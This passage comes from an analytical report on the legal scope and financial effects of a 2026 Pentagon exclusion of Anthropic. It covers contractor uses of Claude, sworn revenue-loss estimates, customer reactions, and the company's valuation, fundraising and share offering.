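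Other measures name a company instead of a model. The Pentagon keeps a list of what it considers Chinese military companies, and a 2023 law has barred it from contracting with them since 30 June 2026. In a July memorandum, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), the Pentagon told contracting officers to treat Alibaba as one of these companies for all purposes except those of one statute, which was the subject of a pending court motion. Anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, so a ban on contracting with Alibaba does not by itself stop a contractor from building Qwen into a product.

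### A software company with one Pentagon contract

Suppose a software company has one Pentagon contract, for a program that helps commanders plan troop movements. The program includes Claude under a subcontract with Anthropic, and the company's programmers also use Claude to help write code, under an ordinary license. Office staff use Claude for emails and invoices, and the company sells private customers a scheduling app that runs on Claude. The table shows which of these uses each measure would cover if the government directed it at Anthropic.

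| Measure | Built into the Pentagon program | Coding tool for the Pentagon program | Office work | Commercial app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending or pausing Anthropic's own contract | No | No | No | No |
| Debarment | New subcontracts above $45,000, unless off-the-shelf | Probably not | No | No |
| Section 3252 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Section 4713 | Yes | Yes, on the government's reading | Only work for the Pentagon contract, if any | No |
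| Defense secretary's order under the 2018 Act | Yes, once in the contract | Yes, once in the contract | Only work for the Pentagon contract, if any | No |
| A statute modeled on Section 889 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Claude is essential to a system | Yes, if Claude is essential to a system |
| Hegseth's post of 27 February | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Section 3252 row follows what government lawyers told the California court, as summarized in Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). The lawyers said the designation applies only where Anthropic is a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon job. Under that reading, a contractor may keep using Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, and may even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system. If the company's program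 planned cafeteria menus instead of troop movements, it would probably not be part of a national security system, and Section 3252 would not cover even the built-in copy of Claude.

Under Section 4713 the government took a stricter position, telling the D.C. Circuit that contractors may not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts", which would include the coding tool. The law's text only partly supports this. Both laws, in nearly the same words, let the Pentagon refuse consent to a subcontract or direct a contractor to exclude a particular supplier from one. Neither provision mentions the tools a contractor uses under an ordinary license.

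The stricter rule may depend more on the contract clauses that the Pentagon's removal memorandum required. Government lawyers had also told the California court that the Pentagon could separately instruct contractors not to use Claude as a coding tool. The software company's best evidence is therefore its own contract. The company would need to check whether a clause covers Anthropic's products and, if so, whether it applies only to what the company delivers or also to what it uses to do the work.

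Some uses remain hard to classify. An office worker who uses Claude to draft the monthly progress report to the Pentagon is arguably working on the contract, while a colleague who uses it to plan the staff party is not. Several trade associations told the California court that their members had "no clear guidance" on products already containing work done with Anthropic's help.

Hegseth's post would have made these distinctions pointless. Read literally, its ban on "any commercial activity" covers even sales to Anthropic. The software company could not have sold Anthropic a license for its scheduling app, and Amazon, which also supplies the military, could not have rented Anthropic computing power. Even Section 889 is narrower, since it restricts what contractors use but does not forbid them to sell to Huawei.

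### Announcements mistaken for legal orders

Announcements like Hegseth's are often mistaken for the legal order. The formal designations that followed his post were much narrower than the post itself, and the government eventually conceded that no statute authorized the contractor ban. Similarly, Wiley Rein pointed out in April that the government had not issued an exclusion order against Anthropic under the 2018 Act or any government-wide instructions for carrying out Trump's post to all federal agencies.

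The announcements still had practical effects, although the agencies that obeyed Trump interpreted him differently. The housing finance regulator said it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, while the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance is received". These effects were partly reversible. On 3 April, after the California injunction, GSA announced that it was making Claude available again in its chat service and through its main purchasing schedule.

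Contractors had reason to be cautious as well. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer would not agree to an injunction against the contractor ban and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". In August, Hegseth had still not withdrawn the ban. The district court noted that the Pentagon could enforce it without any formal step, by quietly giving future contracts to other companies.

After the February posts, several law firms passed this caution on to clients in alerts that described the measures as potentially far-reaching and suggested that Pentagon contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. After the September ruling, which concerned only Section 4713, lawyers at Blank Rome similarly suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. This advice can make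 business sense, because a small company may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to keep it away from one contract. But a reader could easily mistake it for what the ruling requires. If the software company cancels its office licenses on such advice, Anthropic's loss is spillover and does not belong in a count of sales that the order bars.

Press reports can overstate or understate a restriction. Axios reported in an August headline that a judge had blocked the Pentagon's "blacklist", but the Section 4713 designation had not been blocked. A contractor that relied on the headline and put Claude back into a Pentagon product could have broken its contract. Reports can also mislead about dates. In early November, DiMolfetta described the civilian Acronis order as "last week's", based on when it was published, but agencies had been under instructions to remove the software since July.

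## Estimating the revenue at risk

The text of a restriction shows which sales it forbids, but estimating the revenue at risk also requires knowing how much each kind of customer spends and how many will leave. Outsiders don't know either figure precisely for Anthropic. A rough calculation still shows which unknowns matter most and helps in judging the much larger numbers that the company's executives gave under oath.

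### A calculation with four groups of customers

The method divides a developer's revenue according to how much each customer depends on the government:

- **Direct government sales** include those made through resellers and cloud services.
- **Defense-dependent contractors** earn so much from the Pentagon that they cannot afford to annoy it.
- **Other federal contractors** sell mainly to civilian agencies, or do only a little Pentagon work.
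- **The rest** have no government business to protect.

The loss is then R × (s₁l₁ + s₂l₂ + s₃l₃ + s₄l₄), where R is yearly revenue, each s is a group's share of it, and each l is the fraction of that group's spending the developer is likely to lose. A loss of 10% can mean that one customer in ten leaves, or that one in five halves its spending.

Every input in the following example is invented. The developer has run-rate revenue of $20 billion.

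| Group | Share of revenue | Revenue | Fraction lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct government sales | 1% | $0.2 billion | 100% | $0.20 billion |
| Defense-dependent contractors | 5% | $1.0 billion | 75% | $0.75 billion |
| Other federal contractors | 15% | $3.0 billion | 10% | $0.30 billion |
| The rest | 79% | $15.8 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Total | 100% | $20.0 billion | 6.25% | $1.25 billion |

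The government is the only customer assumed to leave entirely, but it accounts for less than a sixth of the lost revenue. If other federal contractors cut their spending by 30% instead of 10%, the total loss rises by $600 million to $1.85 billion. That increase is three times the revenue lost from direct sales to the government. An analyst's time is therefore better spent estimating how other customers will react than determining the exact value of the government's own contracts.

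The restriction does forbid some of the contractors' $750 million of business, because they use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. If that work makes up a fifth of their spending on Claude, the forbidden part is $200 million. Adding the direct sales then brings the forbidden total to $400 million. The remaining $850 million, about two-thirds of all the business at risk, is spillover.

The result is a yearly rate, so it needs adjusting before comparison with a particular year's accounts. A measure that starts at the end of February affects only ten months of that year, which reduces $1.25 billion to about $1.04 billion. Customers on long contracts may not leave until their contracts expire, which would lower the first year's loss further. But a fast-growing developer also loses the extra business that departing customers would have brought. If the developer is short of computing power,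 it can sell a departing customer's share to someone on the waiting list, so its net loss is smaller than the sales it lost.

### The sworn estimates

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, gave the company's main estimate in a declaration filed on 9 March 2026, the day it sued. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces the declaration at length. Much as in the example above, Rao's team estimated the revenue at risk under different ways customers might interpret the government's actions.

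Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk if customers read the measures narrowly and stopped using Claude only in their work for the Pentagon. Customers who read them broadly would fear losing their government contracts if they dealt with Anthropic at all. He thought defense contractors and others who depend financially on the Pentagon were most likely to read them this way, which could cut revenue from them by 50% to 100%. After allowing for how likely each customer was to adopt the broad reading, he wrote that the measures could reduce Anthropic's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

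The 50% to 100% figure applies to one group of customers but is easy to misread as a share of the company's total revenue. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* misreported another figure from the same declaration. It said court documents put the possible cost of the designation at $5 billion, but in Rao's declaration, $5 billion is roughly what Anthropic had earned in its entire commercial history.

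Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, gave narrower figures. According to the Reuters summary in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, he expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts) from existing and expected Pentagon business. He also said the company had expected more than $500 million in public sector recurring revenue in 2026, but that this could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defense contractors cut ties with Anthropic.

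Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had just passed $19 billion. The Pentagon business that Ramasamy expected to lose was therefore worth about 0.8% of revenue, and the whole public sector business about 2.6%. Both percentages are probably too high, because the Pentagon and public sector figures include sales that Anthropic still hoped to make, while the run rate reflects existing revenue.

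Rao's overall estimate must therefore consist mostly of spillover or something close to it. "Multiple billions" means at least $2 billion. Losing all of Anthropic's expected public sector business would account for about $500 million of that, so the other $1.5 billion would have to come from private customers. The midpoint of Rao's range for defense-dependent customers is a 75% loss. At that rate, those customers would need to have been spending $2 billion a year, or about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue. This is possible for a company whose clients included eight of the ten largest American corporations, but outsiders cannot check the estimate because Rao gave neither the size of each group nor the odds he assigned to the broad reading.

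Rao knew the company's accounts and made his estimate under penalty of perjury, but he also had a reason to emphasize the danger, since Anthropic had to show irreparable harm to get an injunction. Four days earlier, Amodei (2026) had reassured the company's customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writing that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected because the designation plainly covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The two statements are compatible if Amodei was describing the law and Rao was describing what frightened customers might do, though each man chose the description that suited his audience.

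The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on Rao's figures in August and called the record on them "unrebutted", which means that the government offered no competing evidence, not that the judge checked the arithmetic.

In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a still larger estimate from unnamed insiders, who predicted that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic "tens of billions of dollars" in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. Ramasamy projected under oath that public sector business would grow to multiple billions of dollars over five years. The insiders were therefore assuming either a much longer period or a large loss of private business, but the article gives no calculation. Their estimate is not directly comparable to Rao's, which covers a single year.

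### How customers reacted

Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, gave evidence that private customers were already changing their behavior. He said more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. The cases below come from his declaration, as reported by Reuters and in Wired's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, and from what Anthropic's lawyer told the court the next day.

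| Customer | Reaction | Amount | Loss at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner working for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Switched to a rival's model | Over $100 million in expected sales | Future sales |
| Financial technology company | Halved its contract | $10 million to $5 million | $5 million |
| Financial services customer | Paused negotiations | $15 million | None yet |
| Two large financial services companies | Demanded the right to cancel for any reason | $80 million together | None yet |
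| Pharmaceutical company | Asked for a contract ten months shorter | Not reported | None yet |
| Grocery chain | Canceled a sales meeting | Not reported | None yet |

Reuters and Wired, citing the written declaration, put the paused deal at $15 million, while Bloomberg's account of the hearing, published in Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*, puts it at $50 million. The written figure is safer because "fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse when spoken. Smith also said that negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million had been disrupted. That total may already include the $15 million and the $80 million, so adding the figures could count the same deals twice.

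Only one case in the table reduced an existing contract by a stated amount, $5 million. The others are delays, harder terms or sales that Anthropic had hoped to make. A bank that insists on a right to cancel may still sign and stay for years. Even if Anthropic lost all of the $180 million and the FDA partner's $100 million, the total would be well below $2 billion, the minimum for "multiple billions". However, Smith's examples came from the first ten days, and some customers leave without explaining why.

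The FDA case is the most serious because the partner switched to another model. It had a contract with Anthropic worth several million dollars a year, and the district court still listed the switch among the harms to Anthropic in August, five months after the injunction. A company that has rebuilt and tested a product on another model has little reason to change back. But this case is weak evidence of spillover, because the partner's customer had itself been told to stop using Claude. The FDA is a civilian agency outside both of the Pentagon's designations, but Trump's order applied to it.

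The financial firms are better evidence, because no law or order stopped a bank from using Claude for its own business. The financial technology company said it was unwilling to commit to more spending because of the "situation" with the Pentagon. In the invented example, customers like these are mostly in the last group, which was assumed to cut nothing. If that group cut its spending by 2%, the invented company would lose another $316 million, more than all its direct government sales.

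Customers had some reason to be cautious. Rao said a major investor told him that the Pentagon had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Wired's questions about this. If it did so, it would have affected companies that no order covered, and there would have been no document for a court to strike down.

Software companies that build on Claude also had to consider their own customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (2026) described legal software suppliers reassessing their use of Claude, and quoted a law firm's warning that contractors should expect questions about their other government contracts too. In May, with the injunction in force, the design software company Figma told investors that the dispute might hurt its sales to federal agencies. According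 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026), Figma had built AI features for those agencies on Claude and might not find a suitable replacement. The disclosure suggests that the injunction had not removed the uncertainty, though it does not show that Figma had reduced its spending on Claude.

### Revenue after the designation

Anthropic's sales grew extremely fast throughout the dispute. The first four figures below come from Bloomberg and the company. The July figure comes from an investment newsletter, Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The last figure is reported third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

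| Date | Run-rate revenue | Restrictions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | None |
| Mid-February 2026 | $14 billion | None |
| 3 March | Over $19 billion | Trump's order and the contractor ban, four days old |
| April | Over $30 billion | Section 4713 designation; the California injunction blocked the rest |
| July | Over $65 billion | As in April |
| Third quarter | $68 billion | As in April for nearly the whole quarter |

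Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by more than half between early March and the April announcement, and the contractor ban was in effect for most of that time. Anthropic (2026) counted over 500 customers that each spent more than $1 million a year when it announced its February funding round. Anthropic (2026) counted more than 1,000 in its April announcement of a computing deal with Google and Broadcom. Bloomberg, in a story published in the Miami Herald, concluded that the dispute did not seem to have held back growth. These figures are good evidence against a sudden, widespread loss of customers. They are much weaker evidence about customers who depend on the Pentagon, because many of those could have left without noticeably changing the total.

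*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second and by about 47% from the second to the third. These rates imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, for a nine-month total of about $33 billion.

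The dates do not support blaming the slowdown on the government. Growth was fastest in the quarter just after the designations. It slowed in a quarter when the injunction was in force throughout, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon only five days before that quarter ended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers more ordinary explanations. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and the data retention rules for Anthropic's Fable model put some customers off. Some people also think that AI use dips in the summer.

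The company went from a profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million in the next quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the swing to the cost of computing power rented at short notice, so it is not a sign of lost customers either. A company that rents $5 billion of extra capacity in a hurry probably has more demand than it can serve. If so, Anthropic could have replaced at least some of the business it lost to the restrictions.

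### Why growth can hide a loss

Anthropic may still have lost revenue. Measuring the loss would require comparing its actual revenue with what it would have earned without the restrictions, which nobody can observe. Suppose the developer in the example would have doubled its revenue to $40 billion, but the restriction reduced that by 6.25%, to $37.5 billion. Its revenue would still have grown by 87.5%, and an outsider could not tell from that figure that $2.5 billion was missing.

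Anthropic's direct losses would be even harder to see in its accounts. Ramasamy expected the company to lose $150 million a year of Pentagon business, or $37.5 million a quarter, which is about 0.2% of third-quarter revenue.

Demand for Claude was also rising for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had run-rate revenue of over $2.5 billion in February, more than double its level at the start of the year. Such growth can offset a serious loss of business from defense contractors.

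Rao was also forecasting what could happen if the government's actions stood, and the injunction blocked most of them after less than a month. The government later cited Anthropic's rising valuation as evidence that the company was unharmed. The judge replied that the valuation reflected the injunction, and that nothing in the record suggested the company would remain unharmed if she lifted it. Her reply is fair as far as it goes, but it also means that the estimate of multiple billions has never been properly tested. The narrow estimate came closer to being tested, because the Section 4713 designation continued to keep Claude out of new Pentagon work. But the Pentagon was still using Claude for some classified tasks in September, so part of the expected loss had not yet occurred.

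Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, the document that a company gives investors before it sells stock to the public. The prospectus warns that Anthropic "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation. A loss is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would want to know about it before buying. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely give such warnings. Investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus left out, but they can also sue if it presents a loss as merely possible when the loss has already happened. The word "may" therefore implies that Anthropic had probably not identified a loss that it considered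 material by the time of the prospectus, seven months after the designation.

The prospectus describes a second government measure that complicates the figures. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Any sales lost in those weeks resulted from export regulation rather than government purchasing, but they reduced the same quarterly totals.

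Anthropic could settle much of this by using data it already has to compare how spending changed after 27 February among defense contractors and among similar companies with no government work. If the contractors' spending doubled while the others' tripled, the restriction probably cost Anthropic about a third of what the contractors would otherwise have spent, even though their spending rose. The comparison would not capture losses that affected both groups equally, such as those caused by damage to Anthropic's reputation.

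The published totals also depend on how Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies. According to Weiss Ratings, analysts believe it records some of these sales at the full price the customer pays, while its rivals record only what they receive after the cloud company takes its share. Government agencies often buy access to Claude through Amazon or Google, so losing $100 million in government sales could cost Anthropic noticeably less than $100 million in income.

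### Kaspersky after the 2017 ban

An earlier case shows spillover more clearly. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove software from Kaspersky, the Russian company that Anthropic cites as a proper target for such measures. Congress added a statutory ban that December. Kaspersky had almost no federal business to lose, since its lawsuit over the ban valued federal agencies' active licenses at less than $54,000, about 0.03% of its annual U.S. sales.

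Households and private companies could still buy Kaspersky's products after the ban, but many stopped. The company reported that its North American sales fell by 8% in 2017, when the ban covered only the last few months, and by 25% in 2018. Its US sales before the ban were around $180 million, judging from the lawsuit's figures. A 25% drop from that level would be about $45 million, several hundred times the value of the federal licenses. Kaspersky's worldwide revenue still rose by 8% in 2017 and 4% in 2018, so an investor who looked only at the total would have missed the North American decline.

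Customers had reasons besides the ban to leave. The retailer Best Buy had stopped selling Kaspersky's products shortly before the order, and in October 2017 newspapers reported that Russian spies had used the software to steal American secrets. Households worried about espionage might have switched even without the ban.

Anthropic's private customers have less reason to leave than Kaspersky's did. Nobody has accused Anthropic of working for a foreign government, and replacing the model inside a finished product takes much more effort than installing a different antivirus program. But Anthropic probably earns far more than Kaspersky ever did from companies whose largest customer is the Pentagon, and those companies have to consider the Pentagon's opinion even if they trust Claude.

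## Estimating the effect on valuation and fundraising

Investors in a young developer are paying for revenue many years ahead, so a small change in their expectations can affect its valuation more than losing the sales a restriction forbids. On 12 February 2026, two weeks before Trump's order, Anthropic (2026) announced run-rate revenue of $14 billion and a post-money valuation of $380 billion, about 27 times that revenue. At that ratio, the $150 million of annual Pentagon revenue that Ramasamy expected Anthropic to lose would account for about $4 billion, or 1%, of the company's value. Any serious damage would therefore have to come from what investors infer about other customers or about what the government will do next.

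### How an exclusion reaches investors and lenders

Contracting restrictions affect valuation and fundraising most directly by reducing expected revenue, including through spillover. Investors look well beyond the current year, so they count business the developer hoped to win as well as business it has. If a small contract would have grown for five years, they count a larger loss than the one in this year's accounts.

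Investors may also pay less for each dollar of revenue because they fear further government action. If they see a 20% chance of a measure that would halve the company's value, the expected loss is 10%, and they would lower their price by about that much even if every current customer stayed. One commentator told Fortune (2026) in June, during a separate dispute over export restrictions, that Anthropic and the administration would soon make up and that "in six weeks it'll happen again". An investor who agrees has reason to want a lower price for as long as the administration lasts, however the courts rule on the first dispute.

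The company's own principles can also lower its share price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock for this reason, particularly if events like the Pentagon dispute drew attention to it. Ordinary shareholders have little power to make the company more accommodating. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust chooses a majority of the board.

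Lenders and suppliers of computing power also have to trust that a developer will meet its obligations. Rao told the court that Anthropic had paid for much of its computing through long-term financing, which depends on that trust. Anthropic's obligations have since grown. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

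A nervous lender can charge more interest, lend for a shorter time or ask somebody else to guarantee the debt. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Broadcom would therefore bear much of the loss if Anthropic could not pay, which gives it its own reason to follow the dispute. The guarantee is not evidence that lenders were worried about politics, since any young company borrowing on that scale would probably need one.

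An AI developer can also lose a supplier. SpaceX, itself a large government contractor, rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice. In *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimates that moving this work elsewhere in an emergency would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

Some investors have other holdings that sell to the government. A venture fund that owns part of Anthropic and part of a drone maker might not want to anger the Pentagon, even if it thinks Anthropic is a good investment. Rao's evidence that the Pentagon had contacted one investor's portfolio companies is an example. In the declaration, which The Times of India reproduced, he also said another investor had sent him a market analysis that called the designation a "sanction" and claimed that no company wanting federal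 contracts could do business with Anthropic. That claim overstated the law, but an investor who believed it would have acted on it.

### The February round with a lower price

The investors who put $30 billion into Anthropic in February received 7.9% of the company. Their round closed before the exclusion, so it is a convenient baseline. The table shows what share of the company the same $30 billion would have bought if Anthropic had lost 6.25% of its revenue, as in the previous section's example, and if investors had also cut the ratio of value to revenue by 10%. The 6.25% and 10% figures are both invented.

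| Case | Run-rate revenue | Value divided by revenue | Post-money valuation | Share of company sold for $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual round | $14.0 billion | 27.1 | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| Lower revenue | $13.1 billion | 27.1 | $356 billion | 8.4% |
| Lower ratio | $14.0 billion | 24.4 | $342 billion | 8.8% |
| Both | $13.1 billion | 24.4 | $321 billion | 9.4% |

Applying both reductions to the $380 billion valuation gives about $321 billion ($380 billion × 0.9375 × 0.9). The valuation falls by $59 billion, although yearly revenue falls by less than $1 billion.

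The $59 billion is a paper loss for the existing owners. The company's budget for chips shrinks by much less. If the owners still want to sell only 7.9%, the company would raise $25.3 billion instead of $30 billion. At SpaceX's price, the missing $4.7 billion would pay for a little under four months of computing.

The calculation slightly overstates the drop in valuation, because the $30 billion of new cash is worth $30 billion whatever the government does. Applying the reductions only to the $350 billion the company was worth before the investment gives a post-money valuation of about $325 billion, and the investors get 9.2%. The calculation also treats the lost revenue as permanent. Investors who expected a court to lift the exclusion within months would have little reason to apply the full ratio to that revenue.

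### Rao's feedback argument

Rao argued that these effects could reinforce one another until a moderate loss became a very large one. His argument has five steps:

1. Some customers leave or put off buying because they fear the government.
2. Investors notice and hesitate, or demand a larger share of the company for their money.
3. The developer can afford less computing power, both for training new models and for serving customers.
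4. Its models fall behind those of its rivals.
5. More customers leave, and investors become warier still.

He also described a more direct process, in which customers avoid a company simply because it seems to be struggling to raise money. He wrote that this process would be "almost impossible to reverse" if it took hold. He pointed out that Anthropic depended heavily on its investors, who had by then provided more than $60 billion, far more than the company had earned.

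Suppose each pass through the five steps costs the developer *k* times as much revenue as the previous pass. If *k* is below 1, the losses shrink with each pass, and an initial loss *L* grows to a total of *L* / (1 − *k*). An initial loss of 6.25% becomes 7.8% if *k* is 0.2, and 12.5% if *k* is 0.5. If *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the process stops it. Rao did not estimate *k*, but his claim that the harm would be nearly irreversible requires a high value.

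The February example gives some idea of how high *k* might be. In that example, a 6.25% loss of revenue came with a 15.6% fall in the money raised for the same share of the company, which is 2.5 times as large. Suppose new investment pays for half of the developer's computing, and each 1% cut in computing eventually reduces its revenue by 0.8%. If investors react as strongly on every trip, *k* is 2.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 1. If the ratio of value to revenue stays the same, *k* is only 0.4. Rao's argument therefore depends heavily on investors treating the lost customers as a sign of further losses.

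The effect also depends on timing. A developer with plenty of cash can wait for investors to calm down, and Anthropic had raised $30 billion just 15 days before Trump's order. A shortage of computing power matters only if it puts the developer behind its rivals, which will not happen if they are equally short. Customers must also find it easy to switch, but many of Anthropic's had built Claude into their own products, which makes switching harder.

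Hegseth's contractor ban could have done the damage without any of these steps. Rolfes notes that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue, and he thinks 15% to 30% of its revenue might involve them. They also supply much of its computing power, and both sell to the Pentagon. If they had obeyed the ban as Hegseth worded it, Anthropic would have lost investors, sales and computing power at once. Rao's warning is most convincing for this scenario. The government later conceded that the ban had no basis in any statute.

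### What investors did next

Anthropic's investors were divided over the dispute in the first week. Mathews spoke to six people who had invested in the company, one of whom had recently sold. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds expected no real harm, since it was "really just one contract", but he was disappointed that the company was arguing about national security in public. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help the company on balance, and said Anthropic had done the right thing even if it didn't help.

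Some evidence supported Hable's view, as Claude had just become the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Android's stores. Rao's feedback process can also work in this direction, with new customers attracting new investment. But the six are a poor sample of the people whose opinion mattered for the next round. They all owned shares or had recently owned them, and most had no reason to talk the price down. The sample excluded investors who had considered Anthropic and decided not to invest.

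The larger investors were more careful. Mathews relayed reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were contacting other investors to look for a solution. The stock analyst Dan Ives called the designation "a nightmare situation for Anthropic". He said in *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm* (Estrada, 2026) that business customers were already pausing projects, and that conflict with the White House and the Pentagon could bring more fallout.

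On 28 May, three months after the order, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its valuation had more than doubled while a government agency officially considered it a security risk.

The investor lists offer weak evidence that investors with defense holdings stayed away from the May round. Anthropic again named six of the seven firms that had led or co-led the February round, but not Founders Fund, a major backer of the weapons maker Anduril. However, funds skip rounds for many reasons, and Anthropic named only the significant participants. General Catalyst, which has also invested in Anduril, took part in both rounds.

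Suppliers of computing power also kept making deals with Anthropic. In the weeks before the May announcement, Anthropic signed agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom. It also signed its deal with SpaceX. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix invested in the round. The California injunction had blocked the contractor ban by then, so these companies were not defying an order in force.

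Nearly every step of Rao's process moved in the opposite direction from the one he described. Customers arrived faster than they left, investors paid more, and Anthropic obtained more computing power. This is strong evidence that the process did not start under the restrictions actually in effect that spring, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without the injunction.

### Why the May valuation does not isolate the effect

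The government pointed to Anthropic's rising valuation as evidence that the exclusion had done no harm. A critic could use the same rise to argue that it had done a great deal, because between February and May Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled to $47 billion, while its valuation rose to only two and a half times its February level. Investors paid 20.5 times revenue in May, about a quarter less than the 27 times they paid in February.

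Neither conclusion follows. The ratio usually falls as a company grows, because a company with $47 billion of revenue has less room to multiply it than one with $14 billion. The announced price is consistent with both a large loss from the exclusion and no loss at all. If investors would have paid 22.8 times revenue without the dispute, a 10% political discount would have brought the ratio down to 20.5. In that case, the exclusion cost Anthropic's owners more than $100 billion, because the company would otherwise have been worth about $1.07 trillion. If investors would have paid 20.5 times revenue anyway, the exclusion cost the owners nothing.

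Other uncertainties were much larger than any plausible political discount. Rolfes calculated that the company was worth between $180 billion and $290 billion if its gross margin, after computing and other direct costs, was below 35%, and between $1.15 trillion and $1.65 trillion if it was 55% or more. He listed five issues that the prospectus had to clarify before anyone could justify a $965 billion valuation. They concerned costs, accounting and corporate control, not the exclusion.

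Investors also set the price at a time when the dispute might soon end. By May, Anthropic had won its injunction, the White House was talking to it about Mythos, and the D.C. Circuit had just heard its case. The price therefore reflected how likely investors thought a lasting exclusion was, so it doesn't show what they would have paid if they had known the exclusion was permanent.

The valuation also reflects the views of the most optimistic investors rather than typical ones, because anyone who found the political risk intolerable could stay out. Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon, so that part of the round is not evidence of a new decision to invest in May.

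Comparing Anthropic with rival developers would help, since a boom in AI lifts all of them while the exclusion applied only to Anthropic. Rolfes put OpenAI's value at 26 to 34 times its revenue and that of the data company Databricks at about 25 times, both higher than Anthropic's 20.5. A political discount could explain some of this gap, but so could Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales, which makes its revenue look larger and its ratio smaller. Finding out whether Anthropic's ratio fell by more than the others' would also require each company's ratio from before the dispute, calculated in the same way.

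### The prospectus and the share sale

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that risks took up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It said that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand additional protection in their contracts, as Smith had described in March. Business Standard also noted a warning that such measures could damage the company's standing with its partners, employees and investors. Anthropic added that selling to the government carries the risk that the government will change its view of the company.

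These warnings were general and unquantified, but they disclosed the dispute to every prospective buyer, and buyers were not deterred. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported a planned range of $70 to $78. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

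Anthropic completed the sale on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. These shares carry almost no voting rights. The table compares the November sale with the two private rounds. Its revenue figure for November is Mowshowitz's third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion multiplied by four, which probably understates the annual rate at the time of the sale.

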